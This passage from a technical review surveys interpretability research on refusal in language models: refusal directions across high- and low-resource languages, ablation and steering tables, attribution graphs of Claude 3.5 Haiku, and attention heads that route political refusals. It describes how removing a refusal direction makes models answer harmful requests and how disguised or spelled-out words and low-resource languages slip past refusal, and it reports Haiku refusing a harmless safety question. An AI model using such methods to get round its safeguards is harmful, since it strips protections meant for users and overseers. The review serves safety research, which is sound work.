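If the languages share a direction, something else must explain why refusal fails so often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. In another intervention, they subtracted the average activation of harmful requests the models refused from that of harmful requests they answered. Adding the resulting vector made the models answer 20% to 70% of the requests they had refused, and subtracting it made them refuse nearly all of those they had answered.

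The later layers can therefore still produce a refusal for these requests if the signal is strong enough. The failure occurs earlier, where the request produces too weak a signal. Like the silhouette scores, this result doesn't distinguish recognition failure from action failure.

### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with after she removed a direction. The numbers in brackets are adjusted for how often it complied beforehand.

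| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

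The correction is needed because of a ceiling effect. After Ivanova removed the Tajik direction, the model complied with 88.6% of Bashkir requests and only 33.2% of English ones, which makes the direction look far more effective in Bashkir. But the model had already complied with 87.9% of the Bashkir requests. The corrected effect is the share of the available room that the intervention used up:

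Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

For Bashkir this is (0.886 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.06, and for English it is (0.332 − 0.049) / (1 − 0.049) = 0.30. A negative value means the model refused more often after the removal.

The English direction has a large effect in all four languages, but the Bashkir direction has almost none in English and doesn't reduce refusal even in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages (those in which the model rarely refuses) don't reliably control refusal in any language.

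That conclusion is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, a corrected effect of 0.63. The Belarusian direction, which Ivanova says transfers broadly, had an effect of only 0.56 in Tajik and 0.13 in Bashkir. The values for Bashkir and Tajik as targets also rest on few requests, because the model refused only about 70 of the 572 in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik.

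The Bashkir and Tajik directions may be poor estimates of a direction that the languages share. Wang and colleagues drop harmful requests when the model's first predicted tokens don't indicate a refusal, which leaves few examples in languages where the model rarely refuses. Removing the English direction reduced the refusal rate from 12.1% to 2.3% in Bashkir and from 8.0% to 0.9% in Tajik. This suggests that when the model does refuse in these languages, it depends on the same direction as in English, even though the direction computed from Bashkir requests doesn't capture it.

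*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) reports that in a harmless task, some languages also did better as sources of a direction than as targets, and others the reverse. In its tests, directions computed in one language increased the use of devices such as metaphor and irony in another from 12.1% to 20.4% on average.

Ivanova also found that geometric similarity between directions doesn't reliably predict similar behaviour. At layer 30, where she computed the English direction, the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to it, but the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions were not. The cosine similarity between Bashkir and English was about −0.01. By the formula above, removing the English direction should have almost no effect on a refusal signal along the Bashkir direction, yet it eliminated most refusals in Bashkir. The similarity also depended on which layers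 were compared. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35–40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20–25.

Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova calls the effect partial, but drops of 47 and 49 percentage points are large. Stronger steering might have increased them, since Aziz and colleagues found that refusal in low-resource languages peaks at greater steering strengths. The study covers only one model. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helps least with Bashkir. WildGuard may also have counted garbled replies, like those in the Somali test, as compliance.

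### Several directions, similar effects

A direction can be enough to control refusal without being the only one that can. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for cones, meaning sets of directions of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b vectors are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Every direction in it should produce refusal when added and reduce refusal when removed. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the higher-dimensional cones, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

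Directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because a later layer can compute one from the other. Suppose an activation is (4, 1) and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (4, 5). Setting the first number to 0 beforehand gives (0, 1) instead, so the second number ends up as 1 rather than 5. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction between refusal directions. They then searched for directions that barely affected each other at any layer, and found several that still influenced refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, which suggests they contribute to refusal in different ways. But the researchers trained all the directions to produce the same target replies, so the directions may be less distinct than they seem.

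In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance. Some involved harmful requests, such as requests for help with crime. Others involved questions that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or based on the assumption that the model is human. They computed a separate direction for each kind in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

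The test set contained 100 requests that a model should decline and 100 that it should answer. Joad and colleagues chose them so that each unmodified model refused half of each group. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma raised refusals to at least 92% in both groups. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. For example, the direction derived from questions about the model's human qualities produced replies stressing that the model isn't human.

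This comparison also has a ceiling effect, because directions of different strengths look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues found that refusals in the two groups also rose together when they steered the model less strongly. But in Qwen, the direction from incomplete questions left the rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

Removing the directions separated them much more clearly than adding them did. In Qwen, removing one direction eliminated between 0.9% and 73.5% of the refusals in a pooled test, depending on the direction. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal eliminated 87.1%, which suggests a shared component. The same formulas could explain why the directions act alike only when added. If two directions have a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, removing one leaves 64% to 84% of the signal along the other, whereas adding more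 of a direction compensates for the mismatch. It is unclear why removing the general safety direction eliminated only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals in the pooled test, when Joad and colleagues report that it made safety refusals collapse.

They also decomposed the directions into sparse autoencoder features. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one subject or style. Directions can therefore share important features even when the angle between them is wide.

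Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, confirmed that a single direction is enough to control safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Directions computed by several methods worked about equally well. But when they instructed the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions together didn't reliably control its refusals. The evidence for one controlling direction therefore applies to refusals of harmful requests, and may not extend to other kinds of refusal.

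### Safety features and language features

A safety direction could also carry information about the language of the request. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave the models potentially harmful questions about technology in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi, and applied a sparse autoencoder at every layer.

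The features selected in each language were the five that best predicted a harmful reply, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language. "Harm features" here are those that predict whether the model's reply will be harmful. Since the questions are all potentially harmful, these features are closer to a refusal direction than to a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests.

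A simple measure of overlap is the share of features that two sets have in common. If two sets of five share one feature, they contain nine different features between them, so the overlap is 1/9 ≈ 0.11. But different features can also have similar directions. Upadhyaya and Sikdar therefore took each safety feature, found the language feature with the most similar direction, and averaged the five cosine similarities:

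E = (1/5) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction of a safety feature and dⱼ that of a language feature. They call a high value entanglement.

Features that predicted harmful or harmless replies were strongest in the late layers of all three models. In those layers, the average entanglement between harm and language features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. In Gemma, the harm and language sets shared no features in six of the eight languages, and entanglement there was 0.08 to 0.13.

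The difference may partly come from the autoencoders. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma they used public ones that other researchers had trained on the base model. The Gemma autoencoders also had fewer features to choose from.

If the overlap is real, the language of a request could by itself raise or lower the harmfulness score. Gemma's low entanglement fits the results of Aziz and colleagues, in which Gemma refused harmful requests in low-resource languages far more often than the other two models did. This is only suggestive, because the comparison covers just three models and different sets of languages.

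Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested how entanglement affects the replies by removing the five harm features at one late layer while the models generated the first 100 tokens of each answer to a Hindi question.

| Model | Entanglement at that layer | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Highly fluent replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.518 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 0.541 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79.3% |
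| Gemma | 0.041 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95.4% |

Llama and Qwen also produced much less text in Hindi, while Gemma mostly stayed in Hindi. The researchers conclude that entanglement predicts the side effects of an intervention. The table supports this only when comparing Gemma with the other two models, because Qwen has slightly higher entanglement than Llama but more fluent replies.

The drop in harmful replies is also uncertain, because the judge models were instructed to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. Some of the apparent improvement in Llama and Qwen may therefore come from broken Hindi.

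In another experiment, the researchers removed the features for harmless replies in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The similarity in this table is between the Vietnamese and Chinese features.

| Model | Similarity of the features | Harmful replies, before and after | Change in share of lines in Vietnamese | Highly fluent replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
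| Llama | 0.028 | 26.5%, 20.1% | −0.4 points | 98% |
| Gemma | 0.223 | 9.7%, 7.9% | −5.1 points | 90% |
| Qwen | 0.809 | 19.6%, 15.6% | −61.3 points | 64% |

In Qwen, editing safety features changed the language of most of the output. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose safety features that overlapped little with the language features, the share of output in Vietnamese changed by only about 1 point, but harmful replies fell only to 17.2%. This is a useful control because it compares two edits in the same model, although the second edit may have had fewer side effects simply because it was weaker.

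The clearest evidence comes from removing harm features in Llama on a second set of requests, without selecting the features again:

| Language | Entanglement | Fall in harmful replies | Shift away from the language | Highly fluent replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.182 | 7.1 points | 3.9 points | 92.6% |
| Arabic | 0.325 | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 88.2% |
| Chinese | 0.414 | 6.8 points | 22.5 points | 80.4% |
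| Vietnamese | 0.470 | 6.9 points | 19.5 points | 80.0% |

The effect on harmful replies is almost the same in all four languages, but the side effects are much larger where entanglement is high.

In all the models, English safety features had little in common with those of the other languages, yet the English direction transferred successfully. These findings can both be true because Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared five features per language, whereas a refusal direction combines the contributions of many. As with the 11 kinds of refusal, the most distinctive features can differ while the directions still affect the same behaviour.

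### Pushes that natural requests don't produce

An intervention can put a model into a state that no ordinary request would produce. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which all natural activations lie within a disc of radius 1. If researchers combine the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), they get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, although each number is normal by itself. Removing a direction can have a similar effect. In the example used to introduce ablation, the average harmless request scored 3 along the direction, but ablation sets every score to 0.

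The difference between the altered activation and natural ones does no harm if later layers ignore it. But the altered activation may trigger a pathway that natural inputs never use, and that pathway may produce the reply the researchers expected. They would then mistake an effect of the intervention for the model's normal mechanism.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the researchers could tell exactly when an intervention relied on one. The models had to choose between "he" and "she" in one task and make a verb agree with its subject in the other. Two common measures of how far an altered activation is from natural ones didn't identify the misleading interventions. On the pronoun task, their AUC was 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

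Interventions trained to produce a particular answer were especially likely to use the planted pathways. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful trained interventions on the pronoun task relied mainly on the planted pathways. Directions found by optimisation, such as those in the refusal cones, therefore need more caution than averages of natural activations.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one type of trained intervention on the verb task. Liu and Chen treat these cases as candidates, and their check can miss a pathway in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. They didn't test refusal.

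When Qwen refuses a Tajik request after researchers add the English direction, this shows that its later layers can turn the added direction into a refusal, but not that Qwen ever refuses Tajik requests this way without the intervention. The removal experiment is better evidence for a shared route, because removing the English direction eliminated most of the refusals that Qwen had produced by itself.

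## Attribution graphs: tracing refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Removing a direction can show that refusal depends on it, but not how the words of a request activate it. An attribution graph is an attempt to map the steps in between. It diagrams the internal features that contributed to one token of a model's reply, and the earlier features and input tokens that activated them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The cases include the same question in three languages, ordinary refusals, and a request that disguised a dangerous word. Later models may work differently.

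### Building the graph

Single neurons in a feed-forward block are hard to interpret, because each usually responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for all the feed-forward blocks at once. Its features are like those of a sparse autoencoder, except that they read what goes into a block and predict what comes out, instead of rewriting a single activation. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one, so the predicted output at layer L is

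ŷ(L) = D(1→L) a(1) + D(2→L) a(2) + … + D(L→L) a(L)

where a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and the matrix D(k→L) determines what they write to layer L. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Replacing the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original blocks, so that the final output on that prompt matches the original exactly.

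Once attention is fixed, the effects of earlier features on a later one add up. A feature s with activation a(s) adds a(s) × w(s→t) to the input of a later feature t, where w(s→t) is the weight from s to t. Suppose one feature has activation 2 and weight 1.5, a second has activation 4 and weight −0.5, and an error node adds 0.5. The input to t is then 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, and t becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

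Each arrow in the graph represents one contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. They then group related features by hand and name each group after the texts that activate it.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contains a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues replaced those features with features for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". They settled on names and groups for the features before running such tests. Some agreement with the graph is automatic because of how they edit the activations, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

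### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a sentence with the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs are very similar. Features in the early layers detect the language. In the middle layers, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, and late features turn the result into a word in the right language. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three pruned graphs, so a shared feature can matter more in one language than in another.

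The graphs suggest that the operation, the word it applies to and the language are separate parts. The researchers tested this by replacing one part at a time:

| Part replaced | New features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonyms, taken from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the original language |
| Word | Heat, taken from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot", in the original language |
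| Language | Detection of a different language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The first two swaps are the best evidence for shared features, because features taken from English worked in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features changed the answer only at about four times their natural strength, so the edited activations were unlike any an ordinary prompt would produce. The required strength was similar in all three languages.

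English still has an advantage, which is relevant to the dispute over whether models work in English. The shared features for "large" connect more strongly to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones, which depend more on language-specific features. An English quotation mark also suppresses features that would otherwise suppress the English word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's middle layers are multilingual, with English as the default output.

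Harrasse and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they built attribution graphs for their small multilingual models. Features in late layers that are active on a large share of a language's tokens help set the output language. The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, which they interpret as a sign that a default language needs a weaker explicit signal. Swapping one language's features for another's made words in the new language more likely, but producing exactly the right word usually required further changes.

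### Overlap between translations

One sentence about opposites could be a special case. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on many subjects, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For every layer and pair of languages, they measured the overlap as

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in at least one

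If each version activates 100 features and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140 ≈ 0.43. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, since some features are active in almost any text.

Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. According to a plain-language summary by Anthropic, the share of common features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model. Two models aren't enough to show that size is the cause.

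The measurement could understate the overlap between languages, because a transcoder may split one concept into several narrow features. It could also overstate the overlap, because Claude's translations may follow the original more closely than a native writer's text would. More importantly for refusal, English, French and Chinese all have plenty of training text, and the overlap could be much lower for Yoruba or Khmer.

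### From particular harms to refusal

Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues traced backwards from that token. In one case, the request combined two household products that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Haiku refused, although it had to infer the danger.

The sequence is clearest for a direct request for instructions to make a weapon. The name of the weapon activates features for weapons of that kind. These combine with the verb to activate features for making one, which activate features for dangerous requests. The dangerous-request features, together with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant, activate general "harmful request" and refusal features, which make the model more likely to output "I".

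These graphs each cover a single prompt. To find connections that hold more widely, the researchers used the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Large weights can mislead, because some connect features that are never active together. They therefore adjusted each weight V by how the two features behave in real text:

adjusted weight = V × mean(a(s) a(t)) / mean(a(t))

If s and t are never active at the same time, the mean of their product is 0 and the connection disappears, however large V is.

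A general harmful-request feature received its strongest connections from earlier-layer features for particular harms, and its connections to later layers led to refusal features. Graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts supported this account. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and they fell loosely into several groups. Lindsey and colleagues take this to suggest that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier, which is consistent with the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

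The features for particular harms are mostly active in text like that used for pretraining, while the harmful-request features are mostly active in conversations. This suggests that a model learns about many separate harms during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general feature that triggers refusal. As further evidence, the researchers report that transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. That evidence is weak, because pretraining text contains few refusals from which a transcoder could learn such features. Comparing the same connections before and after fine-tuning would be a better test.

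If the hypothesis is right, a change of language or encoding could interrupt refusal at more than one point. The features for a particular harm might not activate, which would be a recognition failure. Or they might activate without triggering the later features, either because the model doesn't represent the input as a request for harmful help or because the link to refusal is weak.

Harmful-request features were often active on the line breaks between the user's message and the start of the reply. Zhao and colleagues found signals of harmfulness and refusal in the same part of the prompt in other models. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the "refusal directions" in earlier work may represent harm in general, because their interventions on harm features had similar effects.

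In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) later measured how much of refusal in Qwen2.5-7B passes through one such direction. They traced refusal using whole attention and feed-forward outputs instead of features. After removing the refusal direction, they searched for the connections that restore a prompt's score along it at layer 15. A set of 699 of the 260,956 connections restored 98.8% of the score.

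In a separate test, they disabled the 3,000 highest-ranked connections. The log-odds of refusal, which are positive when refusal is more likely than not, fell from 4.94 to −9.73 on harmful prompts. Restoring only the scores along the direction, one number per token, brought the log-odds back to 4.10, so the share of the loss recovered was

(4.10 + 9.73) / (4.94 + 9.73) ≈ 0.94

These connections therefore contribute to refusal mostly through the direction. This is partly because the researchers selected the connections for their effect on that direction. They caution that the result doesn't show that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

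### A dangerous word assembled from parts

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a request that never named the dangerous object, so Haiku had to assemble the word from parts. It wrote the word, began to comply, and then refused.

The graph suggests that Haiku wrote the word without first working out what it was. Each part of the disguised word separately made certain letters more likely, and the right word appeared because these contributions added up. No feature for the object was involved. Haiku also had a roughly 10% chance of misspelling the word, which fits this account, since a model that already represented the whole word should spell it more reliably. Until the word was in the reply, the model had no representation of the object that could have led to a refusal.

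Once Haiku had written the word, features for the object became active, but the model still didn't refuse. The two most relevant harmful-request features reached only about 30% and 10% of their level for the direct request. The researchers suspected that the model now represented the object but had not yet connected it with the request for instructions. To test this, they strengthened a feature for the combined idea at that point, and this could make Haiku refuse immediately. Strengthening features for the object alone never made refusal the most likely outcome, and raised its probability to 6% at most.

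The features for the combined idea became active by themselves only when Haiku's reply restated the request. They then reached about 80% of their level for the direct request, and Haiku refused after a short delay. The reply therefore began with a recognition failure, followed by a brief action failure before the refusal.

Evidence from another model suggests that the missing word mattered because a word naming the harmful concept is the usual trigger for refusal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for the positions and layers where activations induce a refusal. In its examples, the main trigger was the token that named the harmful concept, and the signal spread immediately to the tokens after it.

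A milder form of this problem may occur when the tokenizer splits a word into fragments, as it often does in poorly represented languages. Harrasse and colleagues found that such words had weaker connections to the most important groups of features in their models. But a model can often reassemble a familiar word within a few layers, whereas Haiku didn't form the meaning of the disguised word until it had written the word out.

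### A spelled-out word in a harmless question

A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described Haiku refusing a related request in which the dangerous word was spelled out letter by letter. The researchers had chosen this request as a halfway case between the direct and disguised ones, and expected the refusal to work in the usual way. They present the results as preliminary.

This time, the graph showed that Haiku did combine the letters into a representation of the object. But features for the object connected directly to harmful-request features, with no features for making the object in between. The verb in the request seemed to matter little. If so, changing the verb to make the question harmless shouldn't change the reply.

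The researchers tried this with a safety question about detecting such a device, and Haiku still refused. Its reply implied that the user had asked how to create one. When the word was spelled normally in the same question, Haiku gave ordinary safety advice. It also answered when it had to assemble the word as in the first case.

The two disguises had opposite effects. Haiku began to answer a harmful request with the assembled word, but refused a harmless question with the spelled-out word. A test that used only harmful requests would count refusals of the spelled-out word as successes, along with Llama's blanket refusals of text in look-alike characters.

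The wording of the refusal was also a poor guide to its cause. According to the graph, Haiku mentioned creating the device because it had already begun a refusal and the sentence had to name something it would not do. When the researchers suppressed the features for the object's name, Haiku refused to identify specific people, which had nothing to do with the question.

The graph didn't show why Haiku refused. The feature for the object can't explain the refusal alone, because that feature was more active for the normally spelled safety question, which Haiku answered. The researchers speculate that Haiku learned in training to refuse attempts to bypass safeguards, and that spelled-out words resemble such attempts. They looked for signs of this, such as a feature for obscured text, but found no direct evidence.

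### Error nodes, attention and inactive features

Attribution graphs are least informative for encoded requests. When the researchers traced the harmful-request features backwards in the spelled-out case, most of the paths ended in error nodes, which have no incoming arrows and no interpretation, so the explanation stops there. In Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, and it is probably larger for unusual text. For one request with scrambled letters, Ameisen and colleagues found that nearly all the nodes on the scrambled part were error nodes.

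Names for features can also be wrong. In the spelled-out case, some features seemed, from their standard example texts, to be specifically about making the dangerous object. When the researchers tried more varied prompts, one of these features also responded to usernames, computer code and an emoji.

A second gap arises because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows little more than that Haiku answered "B" because of the "B" in the question. In the assembled-word case, the model seems not to have connected the object with the request for instructions, and that connection would also depend on attention.

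*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention. The score that determines how much one token attends to another is a product of two vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In the multiple-choice question, the important pairs included "correct answer" features on the right option. Suppressing these features there and adding them to another option changed Haiku's choice. The method didn't show how Haiku identified the correct option, because error nodes hid the earlier steps.

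The third gap matters most when a model fails to refuse. A graph contains only active features, but the cause of such a failure may be a feature that stayed inactive. For example, a conversation activates "can't answer" features by default, so Haiku says it doesn't know which sport an unknown person plays. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name suppress the "can't answer" features and Haiku answers. The suppressed features are part of the explanation but don't appear in the standard graph. The researchers found them by comparing the two questions. Comparing a harmful request in English with its translation in the same way could reveal which harmful-request features fail to activate in the other language.

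Even a complete graph would describe only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. In their part of a 2025 review of the field, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare a graph to a record of one run of a program, which doesn't directly reveal the general algorithm. Several groups have reproduced many of the original findings in small open models, so researchers could build graphs for many translated requests. Harrasse and colleagues used graphs to compare languages, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu traced refusal, but neither group did both.

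## Heads and experts: the path from recognition to refusal

Attribution graphs don't show why an attention head passes on information about a harmful request in one case but not another. Other researchers have studied the heads directly, as well as the expert subnetworks in mixture-of-experts models. They found several places, from the first few layers to the last, where a model can represent harm and still not refuse.

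### One topic, four kinds of reply

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) begins with political sensitivity, which developers handle in very different ways. Probes detected it reliably in four models, but the models' replies in Chinese differed widely. Human reviewers sorted 32 of these replies from each model into categories, and a reply could belong to more than one.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Factual errors |
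|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Frank divides the process into detection, routing and output. Routing is the learned link between recognising a kind of content and giving a particular kind of reply. Yi-1.5-9B seems to lack this link for politics. Probes detect the sensitive content, but the model refused none of the questions in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. Frank presents the three stages as a description that fits the results and notes that a differently organised model could produce the same results.

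The language of a question can also change the reply. GLM-Z1 gave detailed answers to all 32 questions in English, including those about Tiananmen Square, but refused 18.8% of the questions in Chinese, so missing knowledge can't explain the refusals. Frank concludes that Chinese activates a different route while detection stays the same. A preliminary test in his next study casts doubt on whether detection stays the same, because Qwen3-8B had a stronger internal signal for the same political content in Chinese than in English.

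Removing the political direction from Qwen3-8B eliminated its refusals, but 39% of the replies then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The direction evidently held part of the model's knowledge of the topic. In GLM, DeepSeek and Phi, no reply named a wrong event. The share of accurate replies rose only from 47% to 53%, an increase of two replies out of 32, although Frank says that these models simply answer once the direction is gone.

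It is unclear how far these results apply to harmful requests. In four of five models, the political direction was almost at right angles to a direction for harmful requests. But in Qwen3-8B, removing the direction for harmful requests also removed political refusals, so the two kinds of refusal may share later steps.

Frank's corrections to his own early results show that small samples can mislead. The cosine similarity between the two directions in Yi was 0.83 with 8 pairs of prompts, but 0.06 with 120 pairs. Automated judges were also unreliable. Gemini labelled 43 replies as politically evasive, and the human reviewer agreed on only 14.

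### Four ways to find a head

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looked for the components that do the routing. He used 120 matched pairs for each kind of content, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?". He combined four methods to answer different questions.

A small example shows why one method isn't enough. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers. Only the second affects the output, and a higher value makes refusal more likely. After a sensitive question, an early head adds (1, 0). A later head multiplies the first number by 5 and adds the result to the second, so it contributes (0, 5).

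Output attribution measures how strongly each component pushes directly towards words of refusal:

A(c) = u · x(c)

Here x(c) is what component c adds to the residual stream, and u is the direction that favours refusal words over an ordinary answer. In the example, u = (0, 1). The later head scores 5 and the early head scores 0, even though the refusal would not have happened without the early head.

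Directional intervention changes a head's output along one direction and measures the effect on the reply. Frank subtracted several times the amount needed to remove the direction, which partly reverses the head's signal and can produce unusual activations.

Activation interchange is activation patching between the two questions of a pair, one head at a time. Let ℓ(p) be the average negative log probability per token of an ordinary answer after prompt p, so that a higher value means a less likely answer. The ordinary answer is the start of the model's own reply to the control question. For a sensitive question s and its control c, the gap is

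G = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)

and the head's necessity N and sufficiency S are

N = ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activations from c)

S = ℓ(c, with the head's activations from s) − ℓ(c)

Frank reports the averages of N and S as percentages of the average gap. If ℓ(s) is 3, ℓ(c) is 1 and the swap lowers ℓ(s) to 2.9, the necessity is 0.1/2 = 5%. Part of the gap is unrelated to policy, though, because an answer about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely reply to a question about Tiananmen for any model.

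Knocking out a head means setting its output to zero and measuring the effect on later heads. Zeroing the early head in the example reduces the later head's contribution from 5 to 0.

### The gate head in Qwen3-8B

Under four definitions of output attribution, the head that Frank identifies as the gate ranked between 277th and 314th of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads. Most of the top heads in such rankings are in layers 22–23, while the gate is in layer 17. When he instead measured contributions along the direction for political sensitivity, and included only heads up to layer 17, the gate ranked second. The gate adds to the model's representation of the topic, and later components turn that representation into words.

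Interchange testing covered only the ten heads that had done best under directional intervention. Of these, the gate had the strongest combination of necessity (1.13%) and sufficiency (0.34%), and a permutation test put the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance at about 1 in 10,000. Knocking out the gate weakened five of six selected later heads by 5% to 26% and strengthened the sixth. In a smaller test on 20 pairs, knocking out the gate caused an average weakening of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths.

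Frank calls the later heads amplifiers. The gate's attention concentrates on the politically sensitive word, while the amplifiers attend mainly to formatting and position tokens. He found a similar arrangement in two other models:

| Model | Layer of the gate | Necessity | Later heads clearly weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.4% | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.4% | 3 of 5 |
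| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.1% | 5 of 6 |

These effects are reliable but small. Swapping the Qwen gate closes only about a hundredth of the gap, so the name "gate" overstates the head's control. The strongest feed-forward blocks had larger effects on a related internal measure, 5.2 to 8.7 compared with about 2 for the gate. Frank didn't break these blocks down into features.

He also screened nine other models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each had a candidate head with a necessity of 1.0% to 4.7%, but he ran no knockout or behavioural test on them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best candidate was in layer 13 when he used 16 pairs and in layer 27 when he used 120. In Llama-3.3-70B, two ways of choosing candidates picked heads in layers 77 and 26, and the layer-26 head had slightly negative sufficiency. The screens suggest that a few heads often have a measurable influence, but not that every model has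 a gate.

### From internal signals to refusals

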